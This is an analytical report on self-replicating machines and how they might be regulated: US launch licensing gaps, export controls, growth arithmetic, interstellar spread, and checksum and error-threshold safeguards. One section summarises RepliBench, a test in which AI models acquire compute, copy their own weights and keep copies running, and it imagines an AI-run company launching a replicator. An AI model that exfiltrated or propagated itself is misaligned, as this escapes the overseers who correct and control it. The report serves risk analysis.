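The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States under Part 450 of Title 14 of the federal regulations, which eCFR's *Launch and Reentry License Requirements* (2020) reproduces. Part 450 replaced four older rules, and all licensing has taken place under it since March 2026 (FAA, 2026).

The rules mainly address the danger that a rocket will kill people or destroy property if it fails. Under eCFR's *Safety review and approval*, the FAA must determine that the applicant can conduct the launch without jeopardising public health, safety or property. A replicator on board would matter to this review only if it made the flight more dangerous, for example by containing explosives.

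The payload review is more relevant. eCFR's *Payload review and determination* sets two conditions for approval. The applicant must have every other licence it needs, and the launch must not jeopardise public health and safety, property, or US national security, foreign policy interests or international obligations. The FAA consults the Department of Defense on national security and the State Department on foreign policy and treaties, and can also consult other agencies, including NASA.

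Applicants must describe the payload's function, size, weight and composition, name its owner and operator, and disclose any foreign ownership. They must list hazardous and radioactive materials and say whether anything aboard could explode. They must also describe the orbit, any encryption, and the point at which the payload leaves the launch company's control. Finally, they must explain how the operator plans to use the payload during its lifetime, including how long it should last and any plan for its disposal.

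If a company applied to launch a seed and described it honestly, the FAA would learn that the payload was meant to build copies of itself, because copying is both its function and its intended operation. But no question on the list is about copying, and some of the others are written as if a payload were a single object. For example, the company might accurately give the seed's life span as five years, even if its descendants would continue for centuries. The FAA can demand any further information it needs, so a reviewer who noticed the problem could ask about the descendants.

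It is less clear what the reviewer could then do. A lunar factory that copies itself does not obviously endanger public health or property on Earth, at least in its first years. The State Department might have a stronger objection based on international obligations, because the Outer Space Treaty requires states to authorise and continually supervise private space activities. The rule allows the government to refuse a replicator but contains no criteria for deciding when to do so.

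The FAA's payload review does not cover payloads that the US government owns or operates, so a NASA replicator would depend on NASA's own procedures. It also excludes matters regulated by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio frequencies, or the Department of Commerce, which licenses satellites that photograph Earth. FAA's *Payload Reviews* explains that the payload's owner can ask for a decision before applying for a launch. An early decision would help with a replicator, because the government could raise objections while engineers could still change the design.

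The Federation of American Scientists' *There Are Better Ways to Streamline Satellite Licensing* calls this division of labour a patchwork. The federation wants Congress to put most of it under one agency with a clear process for authorising whole missions. It also objects to a Senate bill that would treat an FCC licence as granted if the FCC missed its deadline, since a company could then receive approval without any official deciding to grant it. Automatic approval might save time for ordinary satellites, but for an unprecedented machine it would remove one of the few points at which someone has to consider the mission.

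The government has begun to address missions that no agency clearly covers, such as launching a replicator. An executive order of August 2025 told the Department of Commerce to propose a process for authorising these missions, and Flying Magazine's *Environmentalists Condemn ‘Obscene’ FAA Space Licensing Proposal* (2026) reports that the department has proposed a voluntary one. A voluntary process would help a company that wanted official advice, but it would not stop a company that chose not to use it.

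The other recent changes are mostly meant to make launches quicker to approve:

- In January 2026 the FAA withdrew a proposed rule from 2023 on the debris that rockets' upper stages leave in orbit, a decision it published as *Mitigation Methods for Launch Vehicle Upper Stages* (2026).
- In July it proposed allowing itself to waive requirements under 13 environmental and related laws. AVweb reports that requirements protecting public safety, property, national security and foreign policy would stay.
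- In October it proposed five changes to Part 450, including electronic applications and fewer duplicate safety analyses.
- In November it proposed three more, on flight abort and on spacecraft that break up during reentry. *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, gives 9 December as the deadline for comments and expects a larger overhaul in 2027.

None of these proposals would add a question about self-replication, and the National Law Review notes that the August policy creates no new licensing regime. The 2027 overhaul would be a natural opportunity to add a one-line question about whether the payload can manufacture working copies of itself, and from what. Answering it would take other applicants almost no effort.

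However, licensing applies only to people who ask for permission, so it would not detect an unauthorised launch. Governments would learn of one from radar and from the satellites that watch for the heat of missile engines.

### Protecting the flight and the site

Flight abort means deliberately ending a rocket's flight, usually by shutting down the engines or breaking up the rocket. An officer on the ground or a computer on board compares the rocket's path with limits the operator set before launch, and ends the flight if this large, fuel-filled vehicle is about to endanger people below, for example by heading for a town.

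The November proposals would change when operators must use the abort system. According to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, one would let operators switch the system off and on again during certain phases of a flight, under set conditions. Another would clarify the thresholds for starting an abort. Both concern the risk to people on the ground and would not affect a replicator on a rocket that flies as planned, because such a rocket never crosses the limits.

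Site security protects against intruders and sabotage. US rules require launch-site operators to keep unauthorised people out with guards, surveillance or physical barriers. The August policy also gives the Department of War (the former Department of Defense) and the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to report on how to secure launch infrastructure on federal land and to recommend any further powers or money they need. Guards and fences are among the few safeguards that directly help prevent an unauthorised launch, which would require a fuelled rocket on a working pad. They would not stop a replicator brought to the site as cargo with the correct paperwork.

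President Trump signed Space Policy Directive-5, the *Memorandum on Cybersecurity Principles for Space Systems*, in September 2020. It aims to protect American space systems from cyber vulnerabilities and malicious threats, according to a White House statement published by SpaceRef. The directive covers ground systems as well as spacecraft. It recommends that owners protect command links from unauthorised users, guard against jamming and false signals, manage risks from suppliers, and make sure that operators can keep or recover control of a spacecraft. These principles are meant to guide government and industry, but they do not bind private companies as a licence condition would.

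The directive would help against an intruder who tried to send commands to a rocket or a satellite. It would not identify a replicator in the cargo. Its aim of recovering control does apply to replicators, because an operator could lose control of a population of them. But the directive is about attackers, and a replicator could stop responding to commands because of a copying error in its own control software, without any attack.

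### Export controls and the EU Space Act

A rocket that can place a satellite in orbit can also carry a warhead. Thirty-five countries therefore restrict rocket exports under an informal agreement, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Its guidelines are meant to limit the spread of delivery systems for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to keep the technology from terrorists. The strictest category covers complete rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, which includes practically every orbital launcher. Members' default is to refuse to export these.

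The United States has been relaxing its interpretation of the presumption against exporting launch vehicles. Sean Wilson, a former White House director of international space policy, writes in CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* that the country treated the presumption as a near-ban for decades, even for close allies. In January 2025 President Biden told agencies to consider exports of launch vehicles to certain partners case by case. The policy of August 2026 goes further towards promoting exports and gives the State and Commerce departments 120 days to update the controls. Wilson welcomes the change but notes that the detailed regulations don't yet reflect it. If they come to do so, more countries will have capable rockets, and preventing an unwanted launch will require agreement among more governments.

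Biden's memorandum contained one exception relevant to self-replication. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it excluded transfers of complete production facilities that could independently make one of the most restricted systems. The purpose was to stop a country from acquiring the means to make missiles without further help. This is close to the concern about closure, because a buyer who receives a whole factory, unlike one who receives finished rockets, no longer depends on the seller. But the exception applies to missile and rocket factories, so it would not cover a machine that copies lunar excavators.

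Export controls also focus on goods moving between countries rather than goods leaving for space. A US rule proposed in October 2026 would clarify when launching a military item falls outside the arms-export regulations. Legal 500's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Omnibus Amendments Proposed Rule* (2026) says the exclusion would apply only if the item went into or beyond orbit. The controls might therefore prevent the sale of a replicator's components to a foreign buyer, but they were not designed to keep the finished machine on Earth.

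The proposed EU Space Act would add a regulator outside the United States. The European Commission presented it in 2025 to set common rules on collision avoidance and debris, cybersecurity, and the environmental effects of space activity. The Federation of American Scientists notes that foreign companies would have to comply to operate in the European market, unless the EU recognised their home country's rules as equivalent. The Federation doubts that current US rules would qualify.

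This would give European officials information about missions that US regulators had already approved, and those officials might raise questions of their own. The Act still covers the issues raised by ordinary satellites, so a replicator that avoided collisions, resisted hackers and reported its environmental footprint could meet all three of the Act's aims while multiplying. A lunar factory that sold nothing in Europe might have no reason to apply.

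### Self-copying software is not a launch

People worried about AI sometimes treat software escaping onto the Internet as a step towards machines escaping into space. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures the ability of AI models to spread across computers. It divides the task into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's own files out of the system holding them, installing them on another computer, and keeping the new copy running.

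The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 groups in their hardest versions. The models could rent computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running for long. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, showed success rates on its self-replication tests rising from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The institute still considered success outside a test environment unlikely at the time. AI models have since improved considerably, so these results are better read as a minimum for current systems.

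Software that could copy itself perfectly would still be far from able to launch a rocket. A new copy needs only one of the world's millions of suitable computers, but an orbital launch needs a particular rocket on a particular pad, with hundreds of tonnes of propellant and a payload that technicians have attached by hand. Making more copies of the software would not provide more rockets, and a launch would also need a physical replicator to put on board.

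An AI system that ran a company could also design a replicator, hire engineers and pay for a flight. The replicator would be a declared payload, and reviewers would examine it as they would any other, with the same gaps in their questions. The barrier is the number of people who would have to cooperate, and it will weaken if launch companies automate more of the work. Ranges that handle thousands of flights a year will probably have fewer people attending to each one. The tests on self-copying measure none of this, so a higher score would be weak evidence that an unauthorised launch had become more likely.

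### Once the machines are off Earth

Most of these protections depend on conditions on Earth. Earth's strong gravity makes launches hard, and they are easy to supervise because the rockets stand for weeks at a few known sites. Flight abort protects people who live beneath the flight path. Machines that people build on Earth must pass through this system before they can multiply in space, but the system would not cover machines that other machines build on the Moon.

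A rocket that left the Moon would also not need an FAA launch licence, because US law defines a launch as placing a vehicle and its payload in space "from Earth". McDowell's launch statistics do have a category for departures from other worlds. Many spacecraft have left the Moon, including those that carried the Apollo astronauts home, but people built all of them on Earth. A factory that made its own rockets could send out a hundred machines descended from one approved seed without any official having reviewed them.

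Operators could still supervise the machines from a distance. A radio signal reaches the Moon in just over a second, so an operator could order a factory there to stop. Commands to the asteroid belt take many minutes, so an operator would depend more on limits already built into the machines. The United States is also encouraging regular traffic to the Moon and Mars. The August policy tells NASA to develop a system for commercial transport to and from the lunar surface and to look into commercial robotic access to Mars.

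That traffic would give governments one form of control for as long as the machines needed imports. Every shipment of chips would launch from Earth, so the FAA or its foreign equivalent would have to approve it. A regulator worried about a growing lunar industry could refuse the next shipment, although a large stock of chips on site would delay the effect. With full closure, the machines would need no imports, and regulators could refuse only the launch of the seed itself.

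## How fast replicators could spread through orbit, the Solar System and the galaxy

Once a fully closed seed has left Earth, the chances of stopping it depend mainly on how fast it multiplies. Nobody has measured the doubling time of a machine that works from raw rock, because no such machine exists. Every estimate is therefore arithmetic or a computer model based on an assumed doubling time.

### The growth law

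One machine becomes two after one doubling time, *T*, four after 2*T* and eight after 3*T*. In a period *t* the population doubles *t*/*T* times, so the number of machines is:

*N* = 2^(*t* / *T*)

Multiplying *N* by the mass of the seed gives the mass of the whole population.

If a 100-tonne seed (10^5 kilograms) built copies fast enough to double the machines' total mass every year, that mass would grow about a millionfold in 20 years, to 10^11 kilograms. Ceres, the largest asteroid, has roughly nine billion times that mass, but the machines would match it after only 33 more doublings, 53 years from the start. If each doubling took five years, matching Ceres would take 265 years.

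Most of the growth comes at the end. With yearly doubling, the machines would have used about a thousandth of Ceres after 43 years and about an eighth after 50. For the same reason, a much larger target adds little time:

| Target | Mass in kilograms | Doublings from a 100-tonne seed | Years if *T* is 1 year | Years if *T* is 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceres | 9.4 × 10^20 | 53 | 53 | 265 |
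| Whole asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10^21 | 54 | 54 | 270 |
| The Moon | 7.3 × 10^22 | 59 | 59 | 295 |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10^23 | 62 | 62 | 310 |

The doubling time affects how long the spread takes far more than the target mass does, and it is also the least certain number. Ellery assumes that a finished probe would copy itself within a few years. The NASA team of 1980 thought that a factory equipped to extract all 84 industrial elements would need at least a century, and at that speed the machines would take more than 5,000 years to match the mass of Ceres.

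### What slows the growth

According to Freitas and Merkle, replicators can keep multiplying exponentially only if they have plentiful material, energy and information, somewhere to put their waste, and room for new machines, and if they don't break down too often. In practice, all of these resources eventually run short.

Breakdowns lengthen the doubling time. If *b* is the yearly rate at which machines produce copies and *m* is the yearly rate at which they fail, the doubling time is:

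*T* = 0.69 / (*b* − *m*)

If a population would double every year without breakdowns, its *b* is 0.69. If a tenth of the machines failed each year (*m* = 0.1), the doubling time would rise to about 1.17 years, and matching the mass of Ceres would take 62 years instead of 53. If *m* were larger than *b*, the population would shrink. Marinko's test is whether a replicator makes parts faster than its existing ones wear out, which amounts to whether *b* is larger than *m*.

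Material runs out more gradually than the simple law suggests. Ecologists describe this with the logistic equation, in which *R* is the growth rate when resources are unlimited and *K* is the largest population the resources can support:

growth per year = *R* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*)

While *N* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. When the population reaches half of *K*, each machine multiplies at half its original rate, and growth stops at *K*. The times in the table are therefore minimums.

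Models that omit this limit can produce absurd numbers. *On the interstellar Von Neumann micro self-reproducing probes* (2019) describes tiny probes that multiply as they cross a cloud of interstellar gas. Over about three light-years, 100 of them become 6 × 10^33. If each weighed a milligram, their total mass would be about a thousand times Earth's.

Available energy also limits growth. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) applies the same mathematics to human energy use. The time to reach a limit is *k*/*r*, where *r* is the yearly growth rate and *k* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to present use. If energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, as AI's electricity demand recently has, it would match the Sun's entire output in about 200 years. A population of machines that started at humanity's present energy use and doubled every year would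 reach that level in 44 years.

Machines on a planet would meet a different limit first, because nearly all the energy they use becomes heat. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that 15 per cent growth, supplied by fusion or other sources that add to the heat from sunlight, would heat Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. They don't predict that growth will last that long, and they list reasons it might slow, such as rising electricity prices. But their calculation shows that even the largest energy source in the Solar System would postpone the end of exponential growth only by decades or centuries.

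### The cost of acting late

If people start a clean-up after a delay *d*, they will have to deal with 2^(*d*/*T*) machines for each original one, where *T* is the time the machines take to double in number.

| Delay before the clean-up starts | Machines if *T* is 1 year | Machines if *T* is 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 32 | 2 |
| 10 years | 1,024 | 4 |
| 15 years | 32,768 | 8 |
| 20 years | about 1 million | 16 |

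The delay before a response arrives includes the time to notice the problem, agree on what to do and travel to the replicators. NASA's Dawn spacecraft took nearly four years to reach the asteroid Vesta, and a population of replicators that doubles every year would grow sixteenfold in four years.

Even a large clean-up can fail if it starts too late. Suppose the machines double in number every year and a fleet can destroy 1,000 of them a year. If the fleet starts when there are 500 machines, it will win, because they would build only 500 more in the next year. If it starts two years later, there will be 2,000 machines building more than it can destroy, and it will never catch up.

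The fleet would also have to find nearly every machine. If it destroyed 99 per cent of a population that doubled every year, the survivors would restore the original number in under seven years. With a five-year doubling time, people would have more than three decades to find the rest. Machines that still needed imported chips would be easier to stop, since the supplier could end deliveries without having to find the machines.

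### Earth orbit

Replicators could not multiply for long in Earth orbit, because it contains almost no raw material apart from satellites and debris. The spacecraft launched in 2025 had a total mass of about 2,700 tonnes, enough for 27 copies of a 100-tonne machine, or fewer than five doublings. Ten times as much material would allow only about three more doublings. A large population would have to come from elsewhere, most plausibly from factories on the Moon.

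The danger in Earth orbit is collision. Each machine's chance of being hit rises with the number of other machines, so doubling the population quadruples the number of collisions. Each collision also produces fragments that can cause more collisions. Kessler and Cour-Palais described this chain reaction in 1978, and *Dust to Dust* (2026) calls it a threat to the growing number of satellites around Earth.

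Studies of the much larger swarms that hypothetical civilisations might build around stars show that the danger of collision depends strongly on density. *Ground to Dust* (2025) considers a swarm dense enough to block most of a star's light. If its members moved on completely random orbits, they would destroy one another in about one orbit, or roughly a year. *Dust to Dust* estimates that a far sparser swarm would last around 100,000 years.

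These estimates apply to objects that can no longer steer. Working replicators could avoid one another, so the worst period might come after they broke down or ran out of propellant. At low altitudes, air resistance would bring many of them down within years, but higher up the wreckage could stay in orbit for centuries. People would lose satellites they depend on, and launching a clean-up would become more dangerous.

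### The Moon and the asteroids

The Moon has ore and sunlight, although most of its surface is dark for two weeks at a time. A shortage of open ground could slow growth there long before the ore ran out. Copies of NASA's proposed factory would spread outwards from the landing site, and soon only the factories at the edge would have room to build more.

Freitas and Merkle give a formula for square factories that build their copies on adjoining squares. After *n* rounds of copying there are 2*n*² − 6*n* + 8 factories. That is 16 after four rounds, the same as doubling would give, but only 688 after 20 rounds, when doubling would give more than a million. Vehicles could postpone this slowdown by carrying new seeds to distant sites, but each site would eventually fill in the same way. The Moon is also easy to observe and only a few days' flight away, so a clean-up could start early.

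The asteroids are harder to watch, and because they are scattered, machines there would spend more of their time travelling. If each working machine finished a copy every year, but each copy then travelled for four years before starting work, the working population would double about every two and a half years. Its mass would match that of Ceres after about 130 years, compared with 53 years without the travel. Ceres receives about an eighth as much sunlight per square metre as Earth, so the machines would also need larger solar collectors.

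### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known model of runaway industry in the Solar System is in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which examines whether a civilisation could gather enough energy to send replicators to other galaxies. It proposes dismantling Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun.

The process starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that dig up rock and throw it into space with electromagnetic launchers. Half of the material is suitable for new collectors, which take five years to make and put into orbit. These collectors convert a third of the sunlight they receive into useful power and beam it back to Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assign a tenth of this power to lifting more rock and the rest to processing and losses.

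The five years are the delay between mining metal and switching on a collector, not the doubling time. On these figures, each square kilometre of panels supplies enough energy in five years to lift the metal for several hundred more, so the swarm doubles roughly every eight months. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days. Most of its mass would leave in the last four years, so an early start would give one builder a large lead over any rival.

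Armstrong and Sandberg allow energy and time for refining, though they do not work out the chemistry, so the common objection that their plan omits refining and infrastructure is only partly right about refining. The missing infrastructure is more serious. The area of collectors grows by a factor of more than 10^16, and the launchers, refineries and robots would have to multiply with it, but the model leaves out their mass and the time needed to build them. If this extra work doubled the delay to ten years, the whole job would take nearly twice as long, which is still less than a human lifetime.

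Waste heat is a harder problem. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if the swarm beamed the Sun's entire output to Mercury, the planet's surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate the energy away, some 17 times the temperature of the Sun's surface. Rock melts at around 2,000 kelvin, and even the most heat-resistant material melts at about 4,000.

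The machines would therefore have to use much less power. Even if half of the energy lifted material and the other half heated the surface, which is more generous than the original plan, the job would take about 50 years with the planet kept at 4,000 kelvin and about 850 years at 2,000 kelvin. The 31-year figure holds only if the machines can release most of their heat somewhere else.

But a useful swarm might not need the whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg assume collectors as heavy as iron sheets half a millimetre thick, but expect real ones to be much thinner films on a frame. If collectors a hundredth as heavy worked, 1 per cent of Mercury would be enough, and machines on a 2,000-kelvin surface could lift it in about 14 years. The post also suggests using asteroids, which are easier to take apart and spread their heat over many separate surfaces. The whole belt has less than 1 per cent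 of Mercury's mass, so a swarm built from asteroids would also need light collectors.

Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* reports another criticism, by the Forbes writer Alex Knapp with the astronomer Phil Plait, who estimated that the collectors would need 174 years to collect as much energy as breaking up the planet would use. The time depends on the size of the swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg put the energy needed to pull Mercury apart at 1.8 × 10^30 joules. Collecting that much over 174 years would require only about a millionth of the Sun's output, and a complete swarm that converted a third of the sunlight would collect it in about four hours.

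### Between the stars

Exponential growth cannot continue far beyond the Solar System, because the machines cannot reach new stars quickly enough. Nachtrieb and Smith treat an expanding civilisation as a sphere. To keep growing at a rate *r*, the sphere must widen ever faster, and its edge reaches the speed of light at a radius of 3/*r* light-years. That radius is 20 light-years if the population grows by 15 per cent a year, and 4.3 light-years, about the distance to the nearest star, if it doubles every year.

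After that, the number of machines depends on how many stars the frontier has reached. If *V* is the speed of the frontier and *d* is the number of usable star systems per unit of volume, Freitas and Merkle's limit is:

*N* = (4/3) × π × *d* × (*V* × *t*)³

At this stage, doubling the elapsed time multiplies the number of occupied systems by eight, however quickly each machine can copy itself. Later, because the galaxy is a thin disc, doubling the time would only quadruple the number.

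*Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) shows that copying time matters little over such distances. Its probes travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light, so their longest hops, of 100 light-years, take 10,000 years. They then spend 1,000 years making copies. The frontier therefore advances at 10/11 of the probes' speed, and instant copying would make it only 10 per cent faster. With copying time included, it would cross the galaxy's 100,000 light-years in about 11 million years.

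Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, simulated probes spreading from star to star through a box of up to 200,000 stars. Each probe had a top speed of roughly 9 kilometres a second under its own power, about half the speed of Voyager 1. Some probes flew to the nearest unvisited star under their own power. Others also went to the nearest star but used slingshots, gaining speed by swinging around a moving star. A third group chose whichever star would give the biggest slingshot boost.

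A single probe that could not copy itself took about ten billion years to visit every star with powered flight, and about 100 million with nearest-star slingshots. Self-replicating probes took roughly five to ten million years with powered flight and one million with slingshots. The last 1 per cent of stars accounted for much of this time, because a distant probe could claim a star before a nearer probe was free to go there. Nicholson and Forgan's rough extrapolation to the whole galaxy gives 100 million years with powered flight and 10 million with slingshots.

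The simulation's results are best read as travel times for machines that already work perfectly, because it makes copying far easier than it would be in reality. The probes collect everything they need from the thin gas between stars, make no mistakes and lose no time building. They also learn instantly where all the others are going. The simulated stars are about half as far apart as those near the Sun, and the estimate for the whole galaxy assumes that the trend across 200,000 stars continues.

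Other estimates give similar times. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* cites Tipler's range of 4 million to 300 million years, depending on probe speed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) considers probes that each produce only two or three others, and still finds between a million and a billion occupied sites within a few million years. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all these estimates come from dividing similar distances by assumed speeds.

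In some models of interstellar settlement, large regions stay empty because colonies die out or are slow to launch new ships. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that exploring machines would not leave such gaps, because they need resources but no habitable planets. This argument is reasonable as long as the machines keep working and sending out copies.

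These long timescales might not make the machines easier to recall. A radio signal could overtake probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, but the probes would have to obey it. A pursuing spacecraft would have to be faster than the probes. If it left 1,000 years after them at twice their speed, it would need another 1,000 years to catch the leading ones, and by then there would be machines around many of the stars behind them.

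### Other galaxies

In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, the Dyson swarm would launch probes directly to other galaxies instead of sending them from star to star. The copies that reached nearly every accessible star would then be only two or three generations removed from the original machine. In one version, the swarm sends two fusion-powered probes to each of about 760 million galaxies at 80 per cent of the speed of light. The launches would use as much energy as the Sun emits in six hours, which gives the paper its title.

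The six-hour figure is based on a 30-gram replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg justify this small mass partly by comparison with acorns, which can weigh as little as a gram and grow into trees that make more acorns. With a 500-tonne replicator, based on a 1980 design by Freitas, the same launches would need 11,400 years of sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the weakest parts of the design. If there were ten times as many large dust grains, probes would struggle to travel beyond the nearest galaxies.

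A newer model, in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026), covers only the spread of the machines, not their engineering. Its three inputs are how often a galaxy releases self-spreading machines, how fast they travel, and when the first releases could have happened. If the machines travel at a tenth of the speed of light and the first releases came 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, releases from only one galaxy in a million would be enough for half of all galaxies to be occupied today. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough, because machines that travel ten times as fast reach about a thousand times the volume.

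Kipping acknowledges that the model is extremely simple but defends it as a clear starting point for more detailed ones. He counts a galaxy as lost as soon as the first machines appear in it, and assumes that the expansion never stops and no machine ever fails. The model therefore shows how far such machines could have travelled, but provides no evidence that they could keep copying themselves correctly for billions of years.

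## Copying errors and built-in limits on replication

In Kipping's model, no machine ever fails, but real machines would make mistakes when they copied themselves. Some writers think these errors might remove the limits on a replicator's numbers, while others think they might slowly ruin its descendants until none could build another copy. Engineers have proposed several safeguards against runaway replication, but most have not been built.

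### The dispute over mutant probes

Tipler's argument about von Neumann probes soon drew objections that the probes could mutate. In letters to *Physics Today* in March 1982, summarised by Science Frontiers, readers warned that space radiation could alter a probe's programs and change its objectives. Sagan and Newman developed the point in 1983. According to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011), they argued that a copying error might lead probes to wipe out the civilisation that built them or to break any limit on their numbers. Probes without a limit would, in their view, be a kind of technological cancer, turning all the matter in the Galaxy into more probes. They concluded that a wise civilisation would foresee this and never build the first one.

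*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* reports an estimate of about 10^47 probes within 150 generations, which would then cannibalise one another. The Galaxy's mass is roughly 2 × 10^42 kilograms, so even if all of it were turned into probes, each could weigh only about 0.02 grams. The estimate assumes unlimited multiplication, but travel times between stars would slow the growth long before then. Runaway replication confined to one planetary system would still endanger anyone living there.

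Sagan and Newman argue that the danger of mutation would stop civilisations from building replicators. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, objects that civilisations are not unified in purpose. Once the technology is advanced enough, a few individuals could build a replicator illegally. So Sagan and Newman may have given a good reason not to build replicators without showing that nobody will.

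Tipler's 1980 paper had already answered the mutation argument later used against it. He accepted that mutation was dangerous, but pointed out that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and could build in restrictions so basic that any mutant would be stillborn. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough, and cites computer memory as evidence. Each bit in main memory leaks away and has to be rewritten many times a second, yet errors that escape both detection and correction are very rare.

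Ellery thinks neither side clearly won. Wiley attributes the disagreement to the two sides imagining different machines. Sagan and Newman had in mind a reckless civilisation slightly ahead of ours, adding self-replication to an otherwise ordinary probe. Tipler's supporters picture a brilliant machine that would recognise a defective offspring. Wiley proposes that if people find the disaster hard to imagine with wise humans exploring the Galaxy, they should dismiss it for probes as well.

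This test offers little reassurance about a mass escape from Earth, because the first replicators to leave would probably resemble the reckless case more than the brilliant one. Intelligence would also help only if the machine's judgement were undamaged and its goals included removing faulty copies.

### Wiley's cancer estimate

Wiley also estimates the risk by comparing probes with dividing cells. Exploring the Galaxy would take about one copy per star, or 10^11 copies. A human body goes through about 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many. If copying a probe were as risky as dividing a cell, exploring the Galaxy would carry 1/100,000 of one person's cancer risk. Ellery attributes around 30 per cent of deaths in developed countries to cancer, which would make the chance of a runaway about three in a million. Wiley expects good engineering to make that chance far smaller.

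The estimate depends on how many copies the machines make. One per star is reasonable for explorers that stay within their replication limits, but an industrial population could be much larger. About 10^16 machines of 100 tonnes each would match the mass of Ceres. A human body goes through the same number of cell divisions in a lifetime, so by Wiley's reasoning the risk would equal one person's cancer risk.

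The risk per copy is even less certain. Ellery notes that larger species do not get more cancer than smaller ones (Peto's paradox). A mouse weighs about 3,000 times less than a person and lives perhaps a thirtieth as long, yet laboratory mice often develop cancer. If cell divisions scale with body mass and lifespan, a mouse has around 10^11 of them, the same as Wiley's number of copies. If probes resisted errors only as well as mouse cells do, the whole exploration would therefore have roughly the same high risk of cancer as one mouse.

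Cells' defences also evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a new machine's would have been tested only by its designers. A tumour normally dies with its patient, but a mutant replicator could keep spreading. Wiley's comparison is a reasonable argument against the view that a runaway is certain, but its result could be wrong by many orders of magnitude in either direction.

### What a checksum would catch

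A checksum is a short number calculated from a longer piece of data. Before switching on a new copy, a replicator could calculate the checksum of the copy's instructions and compare it with the correct value. If the two differed, it would scrap the copy.

Corrupted instructions produce what is in effect a random number, so they pass an *n*-bit check by luck once in 2^*n* times:

missed copies = corrupted copies / 2^*n*

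Among 10^12 corrupted copies, a 32-bit check would miss about 233. A 256-bit check would miss about 10^-65, effectively none, and its checksum is only 32 bytes long. Many of the 233 would not work anyway, because random changes to the copying instructions usually leave a machine unable to replicate. Tipler's stillborn mutants therefore look achievable for random errors in the instructions.

However, the calculation assumes that the checker works. Suppose one checker in a billion has a fault that makes it accept every copy. About 1,000 of the 10^12 corrupted copies would then get through, and a longer checksum would not reduce that number. A second checker would help unless the same fault disabled both.

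A checksum also detects only changes to the instructions. It would not detect physical faults, such as a worn bearing or a jammed cut-off switch, or a design mistake, which every copy would reproduce exactly.

Deliberate changes are harder to detect than copying errors, because anyone who can rewrite the instructions can also calculate a new checksum to match. A digital signature would be safer, because approving a change would require a secret key. But if the operators kept the key, the machines could not adapt their own software to unfamiliar conditions, as Hein and Baxter think an advanced probe might need to. If the machines held the key, a faulty one could approve its own changes.

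### Error thresholds

Copying errors might also stop replicators from spreading. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurately a population must copy its genetic instructions to avoid losing them. The starting point is a formula that also appears in Ellery and Eiben (2019), in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*:

*F* = *e*^(−*p* × *L*)

Here *L* is the length of the instructions, *p* is the chance of an error in each unit copied, and *F* is the share of copies with no errors. Suppose machines with perfect instructions leave *s* times as many offspring as defective ones. The original design survives in the population only if *s* × *F* is greater than 1. Below that level, errors build up faster than selection removes them.

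The table applies this to instructions one billion bits long, or 125 megabytes. Ellery and Eiben describe an error rate of 10^-6 as typical of spacecraft communications, 10^-9 as routinely achievable in space systems, and 10^-15 as desirable.

| Errors per bit | Average errors per copy | Perfect copies | Advantage (*s*) needed to keep the original design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 1,000 | practically none | impossibly large |
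| 10^-8 | 10 | 0.005% | about 22,000 |
| 10^-9 | 1 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 10^-15 | 0.000001 | 99.9999% | barely above 1 |

With good error correction, a replicator could keep its instructions intact for a very long time. Crossing the error threshold would not necessarily be safe, because Eigen's result concerns the loss of the original design, and the population might survive in altered forms. The result also assumes that mutants reproduce less well. A mutant whose built-in limit on replication no longer worked would reproduce better than the others, and could spread however rare such errors were.

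### Kowald's failing lineages

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that a lineage of probes could die out even if its instructions never changed. He draws on research into how cells make proteins. Ribosomes make proteins and are partly made of protein themselves, so inaccurate ribosomes produce worse successors. In models from the 1970s, if accuracy is below a critical level, each generation is worse than the last until protein production collapses. Above that level, the error rate stabilizes. Living cells normally stay above it.

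A replicator could have the same problem if a slightly inaccurate cutting tool made the next cutting tool. Kowald illustrates this with what he calls a toy model, in which machines lose 5 per cent of their function each generation. The time needed to build generation *n*, in years, is:

*T* = 425 / (0.95^*n* − 0.1)

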